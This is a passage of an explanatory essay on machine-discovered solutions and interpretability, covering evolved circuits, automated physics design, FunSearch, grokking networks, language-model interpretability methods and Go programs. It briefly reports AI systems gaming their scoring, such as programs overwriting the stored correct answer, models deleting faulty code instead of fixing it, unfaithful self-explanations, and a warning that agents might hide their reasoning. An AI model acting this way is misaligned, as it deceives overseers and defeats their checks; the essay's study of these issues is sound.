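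The chip's makers intended its cells to work as logic gates, whose outputs settle at 0 or 1. But a gate is a group of transistors whose voltage varies continuously, and the scoring did not penalise circuits for using the voltages in between. Thompson thought some of the waveforms produced during the search would look absurd to a digital designer.

He then used a program to find which cells the circuit needed. It held randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one after another, and kept each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic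 coupling.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. It worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that the chip had experienced during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered briefly for one of the tones. When he loaded the final population of circuits onto a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. But another circuit in the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

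### What the later analysis explained

In 1999, Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an analysis that explains much of how the circuit works. Popular accounts often describe the disconnected cells but leave out this analysis.

They first drew the circuit as if its cells were ordinary logic gates. The drawing had three parts, which they called A, B and C, and several loops in which a signal could feed back into itself. The input was a tone that switched between high and low. Whenever it was high, the logic broke the loops in A and B, and these parts settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. Part C, which produces the output, was also static.

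The output changed only after the input went low again, and it reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit somehow responded to how long the input had been high, even though nothing had been happening inside it during that time. The two engineers found this hard to believe, so they measured power consumption, which dropped to its resting level while the input was high. They routed internal signals out of the chip one at a time. They also built a small detector on the chip to catch pulses too short to see from outside, and it caught none.

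They also went back through the circuit's ancestors, as Koza had done with his spiral formula. When the input went low, the output of the first ancestor that responded to the tones oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the input had been high. Part A of the final circuit contained similar oscillations. Parts B and C turned the difference between them into a steady high or low output, a step the engineers could reproduce in a simulation. The disconnected cells lay on or beside the paths that carried signals from A to the other parts, and they slightly adjusted the timing of those signals.

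The engineers didn't find out what stored the length of the input pulse. Simulations of the whole circuit never worked, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips, so the cause had to be some physical property of the original chip. They ruled out heating, hidden signals and other explanations. Their best guess was that an electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere while the input was high.

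Thompson's circuit is therefore partly explained. The missing piece is a fact about one type of chip, which an electronics engineer could probably state in a sentence if somebody measured it. This gap is no reason to think that the circuit relies on a concept humans lack. The incomplete analysis was still useful because it showed that the circuit resets every time the input goes high. From this, the engineers could conclude that it was very unlikely to fail suddenly after months of normal operation, which no short test could have shown.

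Layzell and Jon Bird also tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, in an experiment retold in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They withheld the capacitors that normally set an oscillator's rhythm. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but its output was erratic when viewed on an oscilloscope. It had become a radio receiver. Tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuit amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals happened to be stable enough during the 2-millisecond scoring period to earn the high score. The engineers could explain this circuit fully, and they learned from it that their scoring was faulty.

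### Why evolved circuits went out of fashion

Evolving circuits directly on chips never became a standard way to design electronics. Several problems probably contributed.

Circuits came to depend on the chip they evolved on. Thompson's circuit worked less well on another chip of the same type, and a manufacturer needs a design that works on millions of them. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, but acknowledged that this might not work. Testing was also slow because it happened in real time. A brief test could miss a fault that appears once a week, but running week-long tests would make the search impractically long.

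The supply of suitable chips was also a problem. No configuration could damage Thompson's chip, so he could safely load random ones. The manufacturer later discontinued that chip family, and a random configuration could short-circuit many of its successors.

Cheaper hardware probably also reduced the incentive to use circuits like Thompson's, whose main benefit was that they needed very few components. As Moore's law made components cheaper, engineers had less reason to save a few hundred cells by accepting a circuit that might malfunction in the cold. If this is right, growing computing power made it less attractive to use a solution that nobody fully understood.

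Evolutionary design survived where engineers could simulate the physics well. Dharna and colleagues mention evolved antennas that were good enough to use in space.

### Physics experiments found by computer

Mario Krenn, now a professor at the University of Tübingen, began using automated search in 2014, as a student in Vienna. His group wanted to demonstrate a quantum effect but couldn't work out how to arrange the equipment. According to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial supera a científicos en el diseño de experimentos* (2026), he described the available components mathematically, spent a few hours writing a search program and left it running overnight. By morning it had produced a design that met the requirements.

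Dharna and colleagues give Krenn's account of the method. The program assembled virtual lasers, crystals, beam splitters and other parts at random, and calculated the quantum state of the light they would produce. When an arrangement did something interesting, the program added it to the list of parts, so that later designs could use it as a single component.

Krenn wanted complex forms of entanglement, in which measurements on separate particles are linked. To simplify, suppose two photons always have the same colour. If the pair can be red or green, the entanglement has two dimensions, and if it can also be blue, it has three. Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could produce a three-dimensional pair. He assumed that combining them could give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found a design with ten.

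Krenn needed a few days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to work out why. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all four photons or the second one did, and the two possibilities existed in superposition. The paths were arranged so that the photons appeared to have passed through both crystals. The photons therefore had no definite crystal of origin, which provided something extra to entangle.

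The physicist Leonard Mandel had demonstrated the underlying technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn didn't know about it, and nobody had connected it to this kind of entanglement. Once Krenn and his colleagues understood the idea, they could apply it to many other cases by hand. They published the idea in 2017, and Krenn says that none of them invented it.

The designs also led people to discover a link between quantum experiments and graph theory. When Krenn's group counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked the numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found them in graph theory, where they count the ways to schedule a tournament in which 2, 4, 6 or 8 players each play everyone else once, if the order of the rounds doesn't matter. Physicists now answer questions about quantum experiments by translating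 them into questions about graphs. Several groups have confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory.

According to detektor.fm's *Forschung mit KI*, Krenn distinguishes three uses of AI in science: as a tool similar to a microscope, as a source of inspiration, and as something that itself understands. The ten-dimensional design was a source of inspiration, because the program produced an arrangement that the physicists then explained.

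Krenn later applied automated search to gravitational-wave detectors, which measure the tiny stretching of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. In 2025 he and two other physicists, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, published designs that were more sensitive in simulations than the best existing human plans. They worked out the physical ideas behind some of the best designs and released a collection of 50 for others to study. Some of the designs probably remain unexplained. Other researchers are trying similar methods in other fields. In stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz schlägt neue Physik-Experimente vor*, Philipp Haslinger, who leads an electron microscopy centre in Vienna, says that human intuition about quantum microscopes is often weak, and that computers can find designs people would probably never have thought of.

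### Radio chips and readable programs

Radio chips contain metal patterns whose shapes determine how different frequencies pass through. Engineers usually build these patterns from a fairly small set of familiar shapes. In work published in 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divided the metal area into a grid and let each square be metal or empty. They trained a neural network to predict quickly how any pattern would behave, and a search program used those predictions to look for good patterns.

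Even a grid of 20 × 20 squares has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns, so it isn't surprising that the winning designs look almost random. The group manufactured some of them, and they performed well. Sengupta said that people can't really understand the designs, but that human designers still need to correct the tool's mistakes.

The work didn't produce a simple rule for drawing such shapes by hand, so nobody has extracted the principle as Krenn did. The standard equations of electromagnetism predict what any one pattern will do, but the designs are hard to understand because hundreds of small squares all affect one another. They are therefore more likely to be unsurveyable than untranslatable.

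Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing what kind of thing the search produces. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, searches for short computer programs. A language model writes variations on the best programs so far, and an automatic checker runs and scores them. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, collections of points in a grid with no three in a line. The card game Set gives an example in four dimensions. Each card has four features, each with three possible values, and the largest collection with no valid "set" contains 20 of the 81 cards. Nobody knows the exact maximum size of a cap set in seven or more dimensions.

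FunSearch evolved a function that gave each point a priority, rather than searching for the points directly. A fixed procedure then used those priorities to build a collection. Because the function was ordinary code, the researchers could read it. Alex Novikov, one of them, told Dharna and colleagues that his team noticed the code treated certain positions as interchangeable. This suggested a symmetry that nobody had programmed FunSearch to look for. The team guessed that larger symmetric solutions existed, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and got the largest improvement in the known lower bound in 20 years. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who worked with them, said he learned something when he studied the programs.

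Readable code also made cheating easier to catch. Novikov recalls that some evolved programs found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extends the same method to longer programs and more kinds of problem. One of its programs helps assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres, and the company said it chose this program partly because engineers could read and debug it. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. People can read this method and check it by algebra, but that doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough.

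### What collections of surprising cases can show

Most of what people know about odd machine-made solutions comes from anecdotes. A team led by Joel Lehman published a collection from evolutionary computing in 2020, and Dharna and colleagues describe their paper as its sequel. Their paper contains 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of more than 100 researchers. One is AlphaGo's Move 37 in the board game Go. In another, agents in a video game learned to leave the battlefield because the game's built-in software then took over and won the fight for them.

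These collections are good evidence that such things happen with many different methods. In the earlier collection, simulated creatures were supposed to evolve to walk fast. They evolved into tall towers that fell over, because falling moves a body forward at high speed. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, later produced similar results.

But we can't tell from the collections how often search produces a surprising solution. The cases were chosen because they were surprising, and nobody recorded how many ordinary results the same laboratories got.

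These collections are even weaker evidence of how often solutions are beyond human understanding, because they tend to leave out solutions that nobody could explain. The evolved radio makes a good story because the engineers found out that it was a radio. If they had given up, they would have had only a circuit that scored well for no known reason, and it would have been less likely to be included. Baffling solutions may therefore be more common than they appear in the collections.

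The collections also don't separate solutions that surprised experts from solutions that experts couldn't understand. In one case, a neural network learned to control the extremely hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor, partly by using magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. The physicists were astonished that this worked, but they understood quite well what the controller was doing. They asked the researchers not to do it again because using the coils this way put too much mechanical strain on the machine. The researchers removed those coils from the controller's options and successfully retrained it.

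### Krenn's warning

Krenn thinks computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru, which reported on an excerpt from a book by the science journalist Grace Huckins. He considers this unacceptable because he sees the whole purpose of physics as understanding things from first principles. He doesn't think the situation would be hopeless, though. Tools that break such a solution into manageable pieces might help, and those tools could themselves be neural networks.

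In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Yale University physicist Logan Wright similarly expects that an AI will soon design an experiment that humans can't comprehend.

Both predictions are plausible, but the cases so far offer only limited support for them. When people studied a puzzling design closely, they usually explained a large part of it, and in Krenn's case they learned something new from it. But they had a considerable advantage because the designs were made from familiar parts. Krenn's program used mirrors and crystals that he already understood, and FunSearch wrote in a programming language invented by people. Even Thompson's circuit consisted of cells with a published manual, whereas no such manual exists for the weights of a trained neural network.

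## What researchers find when they take trained neural networks apart

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights, which come without labels, and its internal activity. They have made the most progress with very small networks, where they can check almost every part of an explanation.

### A network that adds by going round a circle

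The best-understood example is a network that learned modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number. On a clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2.

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on tasks like this and noticed an odd pattern they called grokking. The networks soon got all their training examples right but did badly on examples they hadn't seen. Then, after much more training, their accuracy on unseen examples shot up. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned.

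The network was a small transformer, the type behind today's language models. It added two numbers from 0 to 112, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

The network turned out to place the numbers around circles and add them by rotation. On a clock face each hour covers 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The two angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°. The network represented each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on the circle, and combined them using two identities from school trigonometry:

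cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 9, the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. For 5, the cosine is about −0.87 and the sine is 0.5. Putting these into the identities gives a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of about 0.87, which is the point at 60°.

The network then scored every possible answer *c* by computing cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On the clock, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, and its neighbors, 1 and 3, each score 0.87, so the correct answer leads only slightly. With 113 numbers on one circle, its lead would be close to zero.

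Using several circles with different step sizes fixes this. Suppose a second clock moves 150° for each hour instead of 30°. The right answer, 2, still scores 1 on it, but 3 now scores −0.87. When the scores from both clocks are added, the right answer totals 2 and no other number totals more than 1. The network relied on five such circles. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and each number next to it would score about −2.

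Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies (one for each circle) from its output, its error rose considerably. When they removed everything except the five frequencies, its error fell by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple trigonometric formulas, which raised the error by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Such formulas fitted the other 79 units less well, so even this explanation doesn't fit every part neatly.

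Hardly anyone would choose to add numbers this way, but the mathematics is centuries old. The network's method was unexplained until somebody studied it closely enough.

### What happened before the jump

The network had memorised its training examples after about 1,400 passes through them. Its accuracy on unseen sums stayed low until around 10,000 passes, then rose to nearly 100%.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the final network used, they measured how much earlier versions relied on them. In one test, they kept only those frequencies and recorded how well the network did. In another, they removed those frequencies and recorded how much worse it did on its training examples.

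Both measurements showed that the circle method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen sums barely changed. The memorised answers were still present, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes them as noise that severely hampered the circle method. The training procedure also penalised large weights. The memorised answers needed more weight than the circle method, so the penalty eventually removed them. Accuracy jumped during this cleanup, after the network had learned the circle method.

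Someone watching only the test scores would not have seen the jump coming, although the right internal measurements would have shown steady progress. But Nanda and colleagues got those measurements by studying the finished network, and they acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when a jump would come. The jump also depended on the set-up. It never happened without the penalty on large weights or something similar, and when there was enough training data, accuracy on training and unseen examples improved together instead.

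### Variants of the same method

Networks of different designs also use circles to do modular addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of structure in networks that read their inputs one at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the products from the trigonometric identities in a network that received pictures of two numbers and had to draw the answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes that these features emerge during training through a kind of lottery among the random starting weights.

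The networks don't all use the circles in the same way. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues distinguished "clock" networks, which use the method above, from "pizza" networks. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains, a pizza network adds the positions of the two points, without multiplying anything at that stage. For 9 and 5 on a clock face, the combined position points towards 7, halfway between them, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 9 and 3, because their positions cancel out.

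The clock and pizza methods are easy to confuse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested each method's formulas on a pure, artificial example of the other method, and in both cases the formulas accounted for 81% of the variation. So an explanation can account for most of what a network does and still describe the wrong method. To tell the methods apart, researchers need a test on which the two differ, such as whether the strength of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. In all the networks the paper tested, the strength hardly depended on that distance, which points to the clock method.

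*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both implement a single, more abstract algorithm. Whether two networks have learned the same solution therefore depends partly on how closely you compare them.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a network that did its job very well but didn't seem to have learned the principle behind it. They simulated millions of solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 would mean that the predictions accounted for all the variation in the planets' positions.)

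Kepler could also predict orbits, using ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with a gravitational force. To test whether the network had learned something like Newton's explanation, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little further, this time to predict the force on a planet. A network that already used gravity internally should have learned this easily, but this one did badly.

They then ran a program that searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Newton's formula makes the force proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. One formula the program found for the network was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which includes one of the masses, *m*₁, but not the distance. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a comparison model that had access to the true masses,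 positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

The formulas describe the network's poor answers on a task it wasn't originally trained on, so they aren't good evidence of an alien theory of gravity, even though they look alien. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had a set of rules of thumb for particular tasks rather than a single law.

They found something similar in networks trained on records of games of the board game Othello. These networks often made mistakes when they had to reconstruct the board, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently kept enough information to predict a legal next move, which was all their training required.

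Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a separate symbol. The symbols didn't show which bins were next to each other, so the network had to learn this. Liu and colleagues found that it had done so only roughly, and so couldn't reliably work out the distances that Newton's law requires.

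The researchers then trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates. Networks that could use a planet's last 100 positions encoded the dimensions of its elliptical orbit almost perfectly in their internal activity (an R² of about 0.998), and the force less precisely (about 0.9). These networks had apparently learned something like Kepler's method. Networks that could use only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The networks with the longer history made better long-range predictions.

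The first group of networks seem to have learned Kepler's theory of orbits, published in 1609, but someone who searched them only for Newton's force might have concluded that they had learned no proper theory. This finding doesn't show that the original network used Kepler's method, because Liu and colleagues trained different networks on simpler data. They also acknowledge that their technique finds only quantities that researchers already know to look for. Even if a quantity is present in a network's activity, the network may not use it.

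### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull but work very differently inside. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network that calculated each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors chose the most interesting of 15 pictures, and the site then produced altered versions of the networks behind their choices.

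Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving the first one's layout random weights and training it with gradient descent to copy the skull. Its skull looked identical to the original.

Because these networks only assign values to pixels, the researchers could also draw what each unit contributed. In the evolved network, the skull's left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer, and separate units dealt with features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the units contained a patchwork of shapes, and nothing was symmetric until the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network might open the mouth or make the skull wink, but changing one in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

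Kumar and colleagues call this kind of disorder a *fractured entangled representation*. The network handles one idea in several disconnected places, and things that ought to be separate interfere with each other. The researchers compare it to spaghetti code, in which a programmer has copied the same logic into many places.

The evolved network was the tidy one, even though evolved designs have a reputation for being tangled. But the two networks differed in more than whether evolution or gradient descent produced them. People guided the evolution, the networks grew from simple ones, and the site never set a target picture. Visitors may have tended to select networks that varied in ways that made sense to them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that optimising for a single fixed target is the main cause of the disorder, and expect that evolutionary search with such a target would often produce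 it too.

They also accept that a network drawing one picture is a toy example, and their evidence about language models is less direct. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts. When the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times, so it seems to have used different mechanisms for the same sum.

Larger models make fewer mistakes like this, but Kumar and colleagues point out that the internal disorder could remain. If so, large networks might be hard to understand simply because they store ordinary ideas in a very messy way. A person could grasp every idea in the trained skull network, and anyone can see what it draws.

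### Image patterns that people don't notice

Some networks also use patterns that people don't notice. Researchers can alter a photo of a dog so slightly that a person sees no difference, but an image classifier labels it a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, published in 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these errors, which researchers had often regarded as glitches, came from the classifier responding to real patterns in its data.

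They altered a large collection of photos this way and gave each one the label that the alteration was designed to produce. To a person, the collection looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and so on. A new network trained on these photos did much better than chance when tested on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It couldn't have learned this from the visible animals, because their labels were wrong. It must have learned from the faint alterations, which must have resembled patterns found in real photos of cats.

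Other researchers disputed the extent of this finding. Preetum Nakkiran produced alterations that fooled a classifier but taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some of these cases are bugs. Gabriel Goh found that, in one version of the experiment, traces of ordinary visible features might explain part of the result. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that the faint patterns were much less useful to networks trained by other methods. This suggests that the patterns partly reflect the training method and are not simply facts about cats that people have missed.

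If Ilyas and colleagues are right, networks can succeed by using information that means nothing to the people looking at the pictures. But the obstacle may be people's eyesight rather than their ability to understand. People can't hear most bat calls, but they understand that the calls are sounds too high for human ears.

### Tracing single answers in language models

Large language models are much harder to take apart. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, from one layer to the next.

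In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. They trained a more readable set of units to stand in for part of a model, then diagrammed how those units influenced one another as the model produced a particular answer. In one case they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it already represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit".

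Researchers also examined how the same model added 36 and 59. One set of units estimated the answer's rough size, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the usual school method of carrying the one.

A diagram like this explains only one answer to one prompt. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that these diagrams are still complex and need interpretation.

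### Translating activations into English

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in English and another copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. They train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. They reason that if the second copy can roughly recover the original activations, the description must contain much of the information in them.

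The method helped diagnose why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages.

The reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations at one layer of the model. This doesn't mean that people understand 60–80% of the model, or even of that layer. Before the main training, the researchers taught the copies to work with summaries of the text that the model had read so far, and this alone accounted for 30–40% of the variation. Roughly half of the final score may therefore come from information about what the model has just read, rather than how the model is using it. As the clock and pizza networks show,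 a description that accounts for 80% of the variation can still be wrong about the method.

Some of the descriptions are also false. If a text is about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring tokens.

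They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. In the description for the rhyming couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made corresponding changes elsewhere. They then converted both versions back into activations and adjusted the model by the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is decent evidence that the description had captured something the model used, though some of the altered lines were strange.

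### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the chance of producing that word, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They can then list the words a model is most ready to say at any point, including words it never says. They call the set of these patterns the J-space.

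In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied, "nine" appeared among the top words read from its intermediate layers, followed by "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in its output. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. It was about to say "Soccer", but when they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it said "Rugby".

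The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and only about 25 of its patterns are meaningfully active at a time. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists of words are mostly uninterpretable. The basic method also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The Hugging Face article *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on a publicly available model, so the finding doesn't seem to depend entirely on Anthropic's own models.

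But the J-space has a disproportionate effect on what a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which typically made up only 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. They then tried to change the model's answer by replacing one of these parts with that of a different concept. Swapping the J-space part moved the new answer into the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. According to Anthropic, when its researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost its more advanced reasoning.

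At least some of the other 90% of the activity is ordinary grammar, so we can't assume that it consists of thoughts no human could have. When Claude had to continue a story set in the past, it used the past tense correctly, but "past" did not appear among the top words. When the researchers asked when the story took place, "past" did appear. So the model can use an ordinary concept without representing it in a form that this method detects. Pierucci and colleagues see the J-space as a concrete way to investigate how much of a model's internal organisation is open to verbal access.

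Neither method is a good way to find an untranslatable representation, because both always produce words. If a model had such a representation, the Natural Language Autoencoder would still describe it in English, perhaps misleadingly, and the J-space method would still list the nearest words.

### How much of a network people could understand

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that almost all of a network is interpretable if people look closely enough. The Romanian news site Știrile ProTV, citing Business Insider, gives one of his examples, a unit that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata suggests that the unit may be detecting something they share, such as a triangular shape.

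This is plausible, and it resembles the "wolf" pattern that turned out to be about snow. It should also be fairly easy to test by showing the network triangles that are neither cats nor cars. If many baffling units turn out to have descriptions like this, that would be good evidence that networks are not full of untranslatable representations.

But even if Cammarata is right about almost every part of a network, the network might still be unsurveyable, with too many parts for people to understand the whole. Suppose a model has 100 million units, and each can be translated into an accurate one-line description. Someone who read one description every second, without sleeping, would need more than three years to finish, and would still have to work out how the units interact.

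Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a similar argument in 2025 against mechanistic interpretability as a research programme. They argued that large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that people may never be able to reduce one to an explanation short enough to understand. Vafa and colleagues are also cautious, because an account of a network's internal mechanisms may not reveal how it will behave on new data.

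The evidence so far fits both views reasonably well. Nanda and colleagues explained nearly everything about a network that does one simple sum, but it took a lot of manual work, and they acknowledge that larger models would require automated methods. Researchers have explained parts of large language models but haven't come close to explaining a whole one. Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* that no existing tool offers a complete explanation. That could change as the tools improve, particularly if AI systems do much of the work, though people would then need a way to check explanations too long to read.

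### Whether written reasoning is getting harder to follow

Many language models now write notes as they work through a problem, and people can follow the work much more easily by reading these notes than by studying activations. Jeffrey reports that researchers have found cheating recorded in the notes, such as deleting faulty code instead of fixing it.

These notes are a useful but incomplete record of what a model computes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation described carrying the one when the model had used a different method, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do a small calculation while writing about a painting. Training that rewards only correct answers also doesn't specifically encourage clear or complete notes.

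Jeffrey notes that some of the current tools may become less effective as training methods change. According to Știrile ProTV, Pachocki warned in September 2026 that AI agents might now be able to hide their reasoning. Hidden reasoning could be harder to notice than unreadable notes, because a reader who sees gibberish knows that something is missing, whereas a clear and sensible explanation may leave out the part that mattered.

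## What people have learned from superhuman game-playing programs

Games are a good way to test whether people can learn from a machine that outplays them. The rules define winning, so researchers can measure how well people play before and after they study the machine. Researchers can also compare how the machine plays with the ideas Go and chess players have developed over centuries.

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as that opponent. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached 5,185. These ratings imply that the best human would win about one game in 1,600, but this figure is rough because AlphaGo Zero's rating has to come from games against other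 programs.

### Move 37 and the corner openings

In 2016 an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Go players call this a "shoulder hit" and learn from a young age to play it only on the third or fourth line.

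Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind, who was there when AlphaGo made a move that shocked players. He recalls that they wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver thinks the move helped. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

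That estimate is evidence that the move was unusual, not that humans couldn't understand it. Silver says players now consider the move reasonable and it has become part of ordinary Go knowledge. Move 37 is a good example of an idea that people were unlikely to think of but could follow once they had seen it.

AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. People had refined *joseki*, the standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, over thousands of years. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero gradually discovered these sequences during 40 days of training, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which top players now study.

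*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, 3–0 in 2017, and that AlphaGo Zero later beat that version of AlphaGo 89–11. After his defeat, Ke said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

The corner openings are some of the better evidence that learners converge, because AlphaGo Zero could not have copied them from people. But it used the human openings only temporarily, before it found stronger play. Silver was also describing only moves, and a program could play the same moves as people for different reasons.

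### How professional Go changed

Researchers can judge a Go move by using a strong program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the best alternative. If the chance is 51% after the move and would have been 54% after the alternative, the move was three percentage points worse.

*Computers and chess masters* summarises work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of players' decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning became available. Decision quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. A player makes about a hundred moves in a long game, so even a two-point gain can add up.

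Shin and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 with the choices of a superhuman program. The players' decisions became significantly better after such programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these moves became associated with better play.

Players might have improved around that time for other reasons, so another study by Shin and colleagues looked at Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new software. They didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This is fairly good evidence that the software caused the improvement, although army life probably affects a player's training in other ways too.

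It is harder to tell how much the players understood, because they learned from a program that was also used to grade their moves. Someone who memorised its usual openings would score well without knowing why they worked. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have matched the choices of such programs much more often since 2017, and copying could explain part of this. But memorising is of limited use in Go, because most games soon reach a position that nobody has seen before.

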